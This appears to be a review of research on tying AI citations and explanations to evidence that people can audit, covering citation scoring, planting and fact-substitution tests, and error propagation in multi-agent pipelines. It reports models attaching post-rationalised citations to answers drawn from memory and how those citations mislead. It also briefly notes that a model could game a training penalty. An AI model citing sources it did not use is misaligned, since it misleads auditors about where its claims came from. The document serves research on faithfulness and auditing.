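# Tying explanations that models read to evidence that people can check later

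## What it means to tie an explanation to evidence

A model-read explanation is one that an AI model reads first and uses for a further step. People read it later, or only when they audit the system. For example, language models write short labels for the internal parts of other models, and programs then sort and search those labels. A research agent (a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search or a code interpreter) writes notes that a second agent turns into a report. A monitoring model summarises what an agent did overnight, and another model uses the summary to decide whether to alert someone.

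Tying such an explanation to evidence means linking its claims to artifacts, which are stored objects that a person can inspect, such as a passage of text, a test result or a log entry. These links let people check a claim after a model has used it.

The most familiar case is a chatbot answer with citations. Chatbots that cite sources commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents that match the question and the language model writes its answer with those documents in its input. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) treats the citations in these answers as a kind of self-explanation, the model's own account of where its statements came from.

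### From artifact to auditor

A model writes an explanation from a set of artifacts, or at least with access to them. A second model reads the explanation and acts on it by writing a report, changing some code or closing a case. Later, perhaps after weeks, an auditor picks a claim and follows its pointer back to the artifacts. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho et al., 2026) proposes giving auditors a single bundle, called a Minimal Explanation Packet, that contains the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and some signal of its reliability. For an agent that books flights, the explanation is a trace that connects its reasoning to its actions. The evidence includes the customer's request and the inputs and outputs of each tool call, and the reliability signal might come from replaying the run to see whether it stays consistent.

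A model often can't open the source of a sentence it doubts, as a person could, because many pipelines give each agent only the text that the previous agent wrote. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) follows one error through four agents that produce a financial report. The first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second computes an 8.3% rise from the wrong number, and the third writes a paragraph about supply chains based on that rise. The fourth, a reviewer without access to the company's filings, finds the paragraph consistent and approves it.

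Giving the receiving model its own evidence does not fully solve this problem. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held that evidence fixed and varied only the message from the preceding model. Of the 2,667 cases the receiver could answer correctly without the message, it got 297 (11.1%) wrong with it. The rate reached 32% in the worst pairing of model and benchmark. The researchers audited 82 of these errors, and in 77 the receiver had copied the other model's wrong answer. Instructing the receiver to put evidence first did not help. Ignoring all messages would not help either, because removing correct ones lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points.

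Even a citation to a source that doesn't exist can change how a model responds to a claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with an author, a venue and a year attached, but no document to open. Invented citations on true claims raised the rate of false responses by 3 to 22 percentage points compared with true claims without a citation. Real citations on true claims also raised the rate in six of the seven models. On false claims, an invented citation made three models more careful and three less careful. A model's reaction to a citation is therefore poor evidence that the source is reliable.

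The other change is that the reader acts before anyone checks, and a late check has less information to use. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the first agent's output and asked GPT-4o, without access to the true figures, to flag suspicious claims at each stage. It caught 72.0% of them in the first agent's text and 50.9% in the final report. In a separate comparison, an automatic number check at the end left 58.4% of the planted errors in place, while the same check at every hand-over left 16.2%. The design favours the early checks, because no agent remained after the end check to make corrections. But an auditor who finds an error is also too late to stop the step that relied on it.

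A claim can change as it is passed along, even if nobody plants an error. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that the share of outputs labelled equivalent in meaning fell from 74.7% to 62.7% when one model passed claims through five stages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accordingly recommends recording which agents see raw tool output and which receive only summaries.

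### What a person can open

Artifacts differ in what they let a person do.

| Artifact | What it is | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input span | A marked stretch of the text that the model received | Read it in context; alter it and run the model again |
| Activation example | A text excerpt on which a feature (one internal unit of a model) is strongly active, usually with the active words marked | Compare it with the feature's label; look for excerpts that the label does not fit |
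| Retrieved document | A page or passage that the search component fetched | Read it against the claim; look for a newer version |
| Notebook | A file that holds code, its output and comments | Read the code; run it again and compare the results |
| Test result | The record of an automatic check on a program | Repeat the test; read what it covers |
| Log entry | A timed record of one action, such as a tool call with its inputs and output | Confirm that the action took place, and when |

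Rerunning a notebook checks whether it produces the same numbers, but not whether the code measures the right thing. Similarly, a log entry is good evidence that something happened but poor evidence of why. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts such records by origin. The software around the agent writes some automatically, a person or a model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest. A citation that a model generates is a declaration, which the survey ranks as the weakest kind of record. More detailed logging does not make up for this, because even a very detailed log can show only that a document entered the model's input, not that it changed the output.

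### Four tests of a link

A link between a claim and an artifact can fail in four ways, and each needs its own test:

- Existence: the artifact exists, and nobody has altered it since the model used it.
- Support: the content of the artifact supports the claim.
- Influence: the artifact affected what the model wrote.
- Omission: the explanation leaves out nothing that points the other way.

A wholly invented reference is the easiest problem to detect, because the link fails or a search finds no such title. Alteration is harder to detect. None of the tracing systems that Wang and colleagues compared is reported to sign its records or make tampering evident, so a trace is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. A document can also be genuine and unaltered but out of date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether LLM judges, language models that act as graders, could tell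 if a cited document was still in force. Given a correct record of which documents had been replaced, the judges nearly matched a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted entries from that record, the judges caught markedly fewer of the replacements those entries had listed than when they had only the texts.

Anyone can judge whether a source supports a statement by reading both, without knowing how the model works. Research on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) calls this support citation correctness. A correctly cited statement can still be false, because the source may be wrong.

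Influence concerns how the model produced the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful when the document was among those retrieved, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on it. Faithfulness therefore requires more than correctness. They study a failure called post-rationalisation, in which the model produces a claim from what it learned in training and then attaches a document that fits. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers Berlin and cites a page that gives Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a matching page. The output is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing the input and running the model again. One such test plants the cited words in an unrelated document to see whether the model cites that document. The results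 of such tests can still be ambiguous. If a model gives the same answer after someone alters the cited fact, it may have used the document in the first run and fallen back on its training only in the second.

Influence can also occur without support. A tool's output can change an agent's decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing any support for it.

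The distinction between correct and faithful citations rests on an older one between plausible and faithful explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausible explanations as those that convince people, and faithful ones as those that accurately represent the reasoning behind a model's output. They argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could trust the model whenever the highlights looked sensible, yet every highlight would misstate what the model relied on. A correct citation that played no part in the answer is likewise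 plausible but not faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the process it describes will fail on some input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical criterion that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing tests are poorly suited to language models, because the same model can give different outputs and different explanations for the same input. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of influence, and a convincing test repeats the run with and without the change being tested. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

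Omission gets less attention than the other failures. Most of what an explanation leaves out is harmless, such as a retrieved page on a side issue, but omission does damage when the system had contrary evidence and did not use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found unused contradicting evidence in 90% of the failed runs it examined from Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. That figure does not show how often the same thing happened in successful runs. To test for omission, an auditor needs a record of everything the system read, and even that record will not reveal documents the search never fetched.

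### Citation recall and precision

Support is the only one of the four tests with widely used scores. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) had people rate the citations of commercial search chatbots. They found, for example, that the cited pages fully supported 58.7% of Bing Chat's statements. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the two measures in a benchmark called ALCE. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to documents that mix text with other media.

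ALCE replaces the human rater with a natural-language-inference model, whose output φ(P, s) is 1 if it predicts that passage P entails statement s, and 0 otherwise. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. For each statement, ALCE joins all the cited passages and applies φ to the combined text and the statement. A statement without citations scores 0. Citation precision is, roughly, the share of citations that help to support their statement. A citation scores 1 if its statement passed the recall check and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the statement but the other cited passages together do.

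Errors in φ carry over into both scores. ALCE's automatic verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same answers from agents that summarise scientific papers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. On 208 human-labelled pairs of claim and passage, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but rejected only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest rejected 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones.

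LLM judges have done better on narrower tasks. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judge decided whether verbatim quotes supported clinical claims. It agreed with two human annotators on 91.4% and 88.6% of 70 pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which scores legal citations separately for existence, fidelity to the source and applicability, reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.82 between its judge and a human expert, where 1 is perfect agreement. A support score is hard to interpret without knowing which checker produced it.

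Suppose the checker makes no mistakes. A maintenance agent queries a research model about whether a town should replace a water pump, and the model returns four statements with five citations to three passages.

| Statement | Cited passages |
|---|---|
| 1. The town installed the pump in 2009. | A (purchase record) |
| 2. The maker rates the pump for 15 years. | B (data sheet) |
| 3. The pump passed its rated life in 2024. | A and B |
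| 4. The pump broke down twice in 2025. | C (repair log) |

The cited passages entail all four statements, so recall is 4/4. Statements 1, 2 and 4 are each supported by a single passage. Statement 3 needs both A and B, so all five citations count and precision is 5/5. If the repair log had shown only one breakdown, statement 4 would have been unsupported and its citation would not have counted, so recall would have been 3/4 and precision 4/5. If the data sheet itself had given 2024 as the end of this pump's rated life, passage A would have been irrelevant to statement 3, so recall would have stayed at 4/4 but precision would have dropped to 4/5.

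The perfect version's two scores don't measure whether the evidence influenced what the research model wrote. The maintenance agent's question may have mentioned that the pump failed twice in 2025. The research model could then have copied statement 4 from the question and found the repair log afterwards, and both scores would be the same.

Citation recall and precision do not detect omitted evidence. Suppose the search also returned passage D, a 2022 invoice for a rebuild that extended the pump's rated life by ten years, but the answer does not cite it. Recall is an average over the statements in the answer and precision is an average over its citations, so passage D affects neither. The maintenance agent reads that the pump passed its rated life in 2024 and orders a new one. An auditor who later opens all five citations will find no problem with any of them, and will find the invoice only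 by asking for the full list of what the search returned.

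## Retrieved documents: does the citation move when words are planted elsewhere?

One way to test for influence is to copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite, ask the question again and check whether the citation moves to that passage. The test is only worth running on systems that choose citations while writing the answer, because many others add citations in a way that cannot record influence.

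### Three ways to attach a citation

Wallat and colleagues sort citing systems into three designs by when documents and citations enter. In generate-then-retrieve, the model answers from memory, and a search then looks for documents that support the answer. In retrieve-then-generate, the model reads retrieved documents and answers without citations, and a second search then matches sources to the finished text. In the third design, the model also reads retrieved documents first, but it is prompted to write citations along with the answer.

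Citations that a system adds afterwards are, in their words, unfaithful "by design". In generate-then-retrieve, the model writes the claim before the system fetches the document, so the document cannot have influenced it. In retrieve-then-generate, the documents may well have shaped the answer, but the second search only compares the finished text with possible sources, without checking which document the model relied on. It may find the right one, but only because that document happens to match the text.

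Deployed systems use both approaches. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends other agents to search the web and combines their findings. A separate citation agent then reads the documents and the report and decides where citations belong. Anthropic also offers a feature that lets its model Claude cite the user's documents as it answers.

Adding citations after the text is generated has advantages for a person who wants to check claims. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with citing during generation. They used four datasets and, for nearly all the methods, a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each output against a reference list of citations. Coverage is the share of reference citations that appear in the output, and correctness, in this study, combines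 precision and recall against the same list.

On ALCE, the most elaborate post-hoc method reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, compared with 37% and 21% for the most elaborate method that cites while writing. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, citing while writing gave 94% correctness but only 27% coverage, while the post-hoc method scored about three quarters on both. The two approaches performed nearly equally well on a set of scientific citations. Human raters also found fewer citations that were fabricated or from outside the collection in post-hoc output (37% compared with 41%). Saxena and colleagues conclude that high-stakes applications should start with post-hoc citation and keep citing while writing for work that needs precision most.

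The contrast on FEVER is largely due to one method. A simpler system that also cited while writing covered 70% of the reference citations there, with 77% correctness. The coverage gap on ALCE is more robust, since it also appears between the simpler versions of each approach (34% against 62%, with almost equal correctness). Low coverage may also be partly due to the small model. In *Verifiable by Construction*, seven of nine mostly newer models attached a citation to at least 95% of their clinical claims, although this is a different measure that counts claims with any citation and uses no reference list.

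Neither study measured influence. A post-hoc citation that matches the reference list gets full marks whatever the model relied on.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues ran their test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They chose a model that cites as it answers because they expected that kind to have the best chance of citing faithfully. They used 1,444 real user questions from NaturalQuestions, a dataset whose answers are in Wikipedia. For each question, they gave the model the five best-matching passages of about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They had some reason to doubt the model's faithfulness even before the test, because Command R+ first selects the documents it will cite and then often cited only some of them.

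The test is based on the premise that if someone adds irrelevant text to the documents and the answer stays the same, faithful citations should stay the same too.

1. The model answers a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers Carl Weathers and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers copy the cited words, here just the actor's name, to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them. In this example the passage is about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and it now breaks off with "Carl Weathers".
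3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage among its documents.
4. If the same statement comes back, the researchers check whether its citations now include the altered passage. In this case the model cites passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon passage.

The copied text had a median length of four tokens, so it was usually a name or a title and seldom a claim. The researchers tried three kinds of passage:

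| Where the words went | Attempts | Same statement came back | Altered passage cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage fetched for an unrelated question, added to the original five | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage that the model had cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's headline figure, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, comes from the relevant but uncited passages. It is the share of these planted passages that the model cited when it repeated its statement, not an estimate for ordinary answers, where nobody has planted anything. As a share of all 702 attempts, the figure would be 39%. In this experiment, the model often did not strictly move a citation but kept its old ones and added the altered passage, as in the Nixon case.

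The test would be invalid if the altered passages contained the claim. To check, the researchers took the cases in which the model had cited an altered passage and asked the question again with different documents. Among the 273 cases with relevant passages, the model repeated the statement 57 times when given only the altered passage and 111 times when given the originally cited passages, so most altered passages do not seem to contain the claim. The researchers had expected the model to repeat the statement almost never with the altered passages and far more often with the original ones. They suggest that in the 57 cases the model may have answered from memory or taken the planted words as a hint. The low figure for the original passages could come from unstable answers or from original citations that were unfaithful. The check does not show which of these explanations is right.

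### Adding a control

Any edit to the input might change the citations, whatever the edit contains. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore repeated the experiment with a control run and subtracted its result:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is the share of cases in which the model cites a passage after words are planted in it. The second is the share in which it cites the same passage, in the same position, without those words. The difference is the effect of the planted words.

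Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and planted them in another document. One question asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article on Ledger. They added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still there.

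Their main variant plants words in a retrieved passage that the model did not cite for the claim:

| Dataset | Cited after planting | Cited in the control | Attr (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0 |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1 |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8 |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9 |

The zeros in the control column follow from the design. The model always chose the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same output. Removing the four words restores the original input, and therefore the original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim. A control was needed when the words went into a passage from an unrelated question, because the new passage might attract citations by itself. Without the planted words, the foreign passage drew a citation in only 17 of 7,625 cases across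 all the models tested. The attributable rate in this variant ranged from 2.1 to 10.8 points for Qwen.

The control made the largest difference for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. When a citation anywhere in the new answer counts, the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, which would suggest widespread post-rationalisation if there were no control. The control rate is 100%, because the researchers chose these passages for having been cited, so subtracting it gives a negative effect on all four datasets, between −10.4 and −21.1 points. Counting only the citation attached to the claim itself gives a real effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. This criticism doesn't apply to Wallat and colleagues' 55% for the corresponding variant, since they also counted only citations for the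 copied statement.

The results for relevant but uncited passages still differ widely, with 57% for Command R+ and at most 14.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two studies tested different models and also counted differently. Wallat and colleagues discarded cases in which the statement did not return, whereas Khan and Bhuyan kept them. The citation format probably matters as well, because Command R+ could add the altered passage to its existing citations, while Qwen had to drop the original citation to cite the new one. The data matter too, as the low rate on RAGTruth shows, so a figure from one dataset shouldn't be quoted as a property of the model. RAGTruth's passages are web text and its answers are longer, and Khan and Bhuyan can't say which of these lowers the rate.

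### Search agents rewarded for correct answers

Developers increasingly train search agents by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when an automatic check accepts its final answer. An agent that gets better at finding answers in documents might also get better at citing the documents it used. Khan and Bhuyan tested three open agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model, which served as the baseline. All four models received the same five passages and the agents could not run searches, so any difference had to come from how they cited.

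On NaturalQuestions, the baseline followed the planted words in 14.0% of cases, compared with 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% for the three agents. Across the four datasets, Search-R1 differed from the baseline by −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points and ReSearch by −1.6 to +0.8, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search followed the planted words more often than the baseline on every dataset, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%), and it was not significant in two alternative versions of the analysis.

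The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely. But on NaturalQuestions, a 7-point improvement would halve the baseline rate, so the study could easily have missed an agent that followed planted words a quarter less often. Khan and Bhuyan attribute the result to the reward. R-Search is also rewarded for steps in its search, but no agent's reward depends on what it cites.

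The agents had also learned to search over several turns, but here they had to answer at once from passages they had not chosen. The test covers only the questions that a model answered, and Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the NaturalQuestions items, compared with 30% for the baseline. Agents might still cite faithfully when they run their own searches.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training and penalizing the model whenever its citation moves to the passage with the planted words. The test takes little compute and needs no LLM judge. But a model could reduce the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, without becoming any more likely to cite what it used.

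### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful, which goes further than their test supports. Post-rationalisation concerns how the model arrived at its first answer, but the planting test measures how it cites in a second answer, after someone has changed the documents.

Suppose that Qwen took Ledger's name from the Ledger passage and then chose its citation by looking for a passage with similar wording. In the first run, the Ledger passage is the best match, so Qwen cites the passage it used. In the second run, the cartoon summary contains four of the exact words, and the citation moves there. The original citation would still be faithful, because the cited passage shaped the answer, even though the model chose it by a crude method. The citation could have moved in the same way if the model had known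 the answer from training.

A citation that doesn't move is also inconclusive. A model could answer from memory, then read all five passages carefully and cite the one that best supports its answer. It would pass every planting test without having used the cited passage to produce the answer. The 14.0% on NaturalQuestions therefore measures how often a few matching words are enough to redirect a citation, and the share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower. Such redirection is still a problem, because a citation that a stray phrase can redirect is weak evidence of where a claim came from, even when it names the right passage.

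Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of the moved citations, in which the model was following instructions. The prompt told it to answer only from the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the claim's words. They have not checked a sample by hand to see how often this reading fits. It is more believable for "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a text about the Joker than for an actor's name at the end of a Nixon speech. They also always planted the words at the end of the passage, so a preference for text in that position could explain part of the effect. Wallat and colleagues note that their own test also assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer. Checking this would require looking inside the model.

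van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal activations (the numbers that a model computes as it processes text) from one run into the other, to see which of them changed the model's preference for starting a citation. Much depended on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences. They infer that the decision to cite may run alongside the production of the answer and need not result from it.

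This fits the word-matching account of the Ledger case, but the evidence is indirect. The main experiments used one small model and one document at a time, so they tested whether the model cites, not which of several passages it picks. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not check whether answering and citing share the same internal parts. They argue that tests of inputs and outputs cannot settle faithfulness, since the same text can come from a document or from memory. Some such tests still get closer to settling it than planting words does. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replace the fact itself in the passages and see whether the answer changes.

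### Is support enough?

Even if all these results are correct, they may not matter to someone checking facts. If the cited page shows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the statement is verified, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) supply the terms for this objection in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative source supports a statement, and a contributive source helped to cause it. They define contributive sources as training data, and *ContextCite* (2024) applies the same distinction to passages in the model's input. Whether a source corroborates a sentence doesn't depend on which model wrote it. For fact-checking, Worledge and colleagues hold that one corroborating source is enough to take a statement as true if the sources are trustworthy, up to date and free of contradictions.

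The planting results are a weaker answer to this objection than they may seem. Khan and Bhuyan write that an auditor who opens the cartoon passage will find the claim's wording there and leave reassured. But they also note that the passage does not support the claim, so a competent support check would reject the citation without any knowledge of how the model works. The harder case for the objection is a correct citation that the model did not use.

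Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage can't confirm a claim it did not produce, even if the two agree. If a model picks its citation after it has the answer, the passage will agree because the model chose it for agreeing. This is too strong as a general rule, since an official record of Germany's capital is good evidence no matter who consults it or why. But their argument holds when the available documents disagree. A model that already has an answer can cite the one page that supports it and ignore four that don't, and the citation will look the same as one from a model that had weighed all five. This objection to their argument therefore depends mostly on the sources not contradicting each other, which a system that searches the open web can't guarantee.

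The objection also assumes that someone can check support reliably, but in many pipelines the checker is another model. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models as checkers of legal citations by changing the cited page to another page of the same case. In the basic setup, thirteen model configurations caught between 37% and 61% of the wrong pages, and the one that caught the most also flagged 35% of the sound citations. The models tended to accept a page on the right topic without checking that it stated the precise point. Such a checker is likely to be weakest on passages that share a claim's subject and wording but not its content, which is also where the citing model is weakest.

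Wallat and colleagues want citations to let readers judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, which works only if the model drew the answer from those sources. They suggest that a model should leave a statement from memory uncited, or cite "model memory" as its source. Common scoring penalizes this, because ALCE's citation recall gives an uncited statement zero. A system that followed the suggestion would score lower than one that found a matching page for every sentence.

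The objection is right for a single statement checked against a well-kept collection, and the post-hoc citation that Saxena and colleagues recommend works well there. Repairing a system requires more. Worledge and colleagues list debugging among the tasks that need both kinds of source, and this applies to retrieved pages too. Suppose a publisher retracts a page that a research agent has cited for five claims, and another agent has already acted on the research agent's report. If the citations are faithful, an auditor can trace which decisions depended on the page and review them. If the research agent instead wrote the five claims from memory, removing the page will not stop it from making them again. Other claims that did come from the page may cite different documents, so the auditor will have no reason to look at them.

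## Retrieved documents: does the answer change when the cited fact is changed?

The planting test shows whether a citation changes, but not where the answer came from. Abbas and colleagues test the answer itself by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asking the question again. The model should give the false version if it relied on the passages and repeat the original if it relied on its training.

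### Replacing a date

The test uses numbers, mostly years, because software can find and replace them automatically. One question was when the Seljuk Empire began and ended.

1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers from five retrieved passages and gives 1037 as the founding year, as the passages do.
2. The software replaces 1037 with 1866 in every passage and every passage title.
3. The model answers the same question again from the altered passages.
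4. If the new answer gives 1866, the researchers label the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives 1037, they label it as coming from memory. An answer with neither year gets no label.

The model again wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited passages 1 and 2, although they no longer gave that date. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model gave that date. The answer is plainly wrong, but its citations correctly identify where the date came from.

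The label applies only to the number. In another example, the user asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The altered passages dated the film to 1952, but the model wrote 1977 and named Jerry Reed. The date came from memory, but the test doesn't show where the model got the actor's name, which was the answer the user had asked for.

### How often the original date came back

The main experiment ran six open models on 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. The software skipped any number that also appeared in the question, since the model could copy it from there.

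| Model | Labelled claims | From memory | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, although the differences between the 3B, 7B and 14B models are not clear-cut. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. All six models are small by current standards. The substitution requires only control over the input, so anyone who runs a retrieval pipeline could repeat it on a larger model.

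The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory and for 93% to 98% of those they based on the passage. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing from the presence of a citation about where the number came from.

The rates depend heavily on how far the replacement date is from the true one. The table's figures come from shifts of 18 to 40 years. With shifts of 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. With shifts of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model may reject a wildly wrong date even if it used the original passage normally, so the test partly measures resistance to contradiction. Abbas and colleagues accept this and consider the smallest shifts the best approximation to provenance. The Seljuk case is a poor one by that standard, because the software treated only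 numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and rescaled all others, which moved the founding of the empire by more than eight centuries. But leaving out the 25 claims affected by this and similar flaws lowers the 7B rate only to 8.0%.

Qwen2.5-7B's rate also depended on the prompt. It rose from 5.4% with no worked examples to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

A more serious error in the first version of the test was that the software edited the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then have 2029 in its text, and the test would count a model that took 2016 from the title as answering from memory. The researchers discovered this when human judges disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them for this reason. Editing the titles as well, and excluding numbers that appear in the question, cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from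 18.7% to 8.2% and Llama's from 22.3% to 15.7%. On two other question sets, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from about 15% to 4.5% and 2.4%, although these corrected figures are based on only four and three claims. Any test of this kind will overstate reliance on memory if even one copy of the original fact stays visible.

### Answers that question the source

After the correction, three graduate students judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 82.8% of cases, while any two of them agreed in 75% to 81%. In 18 of the 20 mismatches, the software had labeled the claim as coming from the passages, while the students judged that it came from memory.

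In 15 of those 18 cases, the model repeated the passage's date while objecting to it. For example, when the altered passages said that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, the model gave December 20, 2029, cited two passages and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues count an answer as flagged when it questions the source and contains both dates. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 25.7% of its records, and no other model flagged more than 0.9%. Even with shifts of 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-14B flagged 7.9%.

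The researchers count flagged answers as passage-based because these answers give the passage's date. If flagged answers were excluded, the 14B model's from-memory rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%. A flagged answer is more useful to an auditor than either plain answer because it records the conflict. But flagging also suggests a limit to the method, because a model that notices the alteration may not treat altered documents as it treats ordinary ones.

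### Can a support check find these claims?

Substitution requires a second answer for every claim, so a cheaper detector would be useful. Such a detector gives each claim a suspicion score. The usual measure of its quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

AUROC = P(score of a from-memory claim > score of a passage-based claim)

The two claims are drawn at random, and a tie counts as half. A detector that scores claims at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every from-memory claim above every other claim has an AUROC of 1.

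Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support from the cited document shows that a model made a claim from memory. They measured support with a natural-language-inference model and got AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.55, which is no better than guessing. Three other such models did not help. Abbas and colleagues argue that the problem is structural, because a model that answers from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so the claim passes the check.

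That explanation doesn't fit their experiment. The software had removed the original date from every passage, so no cited passage could support it. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 from-memory claims cited a passage containing the claimed number, whereas 96.5% of its cited passage-based claims did. A competent checker should reject the 35 and accept most of the others, which would put its AUROC close to 1. This checker instead gave the from-memory claims higher average support (0.329, against 0.214 for the passage-based claims). An average of 0.214 is also strikingly low for claims whose dates were nearly always in the cited passage. The result is mainly evidence that this checker was poor at comparing dates.

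Other models do much better at such comparisons. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, paired Wikipedia sentences from before and after someone revised a number, and had models check the same claim against each. Without special training, Qwen3-8B judged 91% of these cases correctly and got both versions right in 84% of pairs. Fine-tuning on similar pairs raised these figures to 98% and 97%. In a separate test that replaced numbers in true claims with random ones, GPT-5.4 Pro caught 90% of the errors.

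Those tests gave the checker evidence known to be relevant to the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM judges on claims that cited live web pages. Many of the claims contained deliberate errors. One was that the Taylor series is a finite sum, but the textbook it cited defines the series as infinite. On factual support, the judges' chance-corrected agreement with human-reviewed labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and no judge was clearly best. A good checker would therefore probably notice many, but not all, of the contradictions in the altered passages.

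The structural argument is right for unaltered passages, because a post-rationalised citation supports its claim by definition and even a perfect checker should accept it. An experiment with altered passages cannot test this argument.

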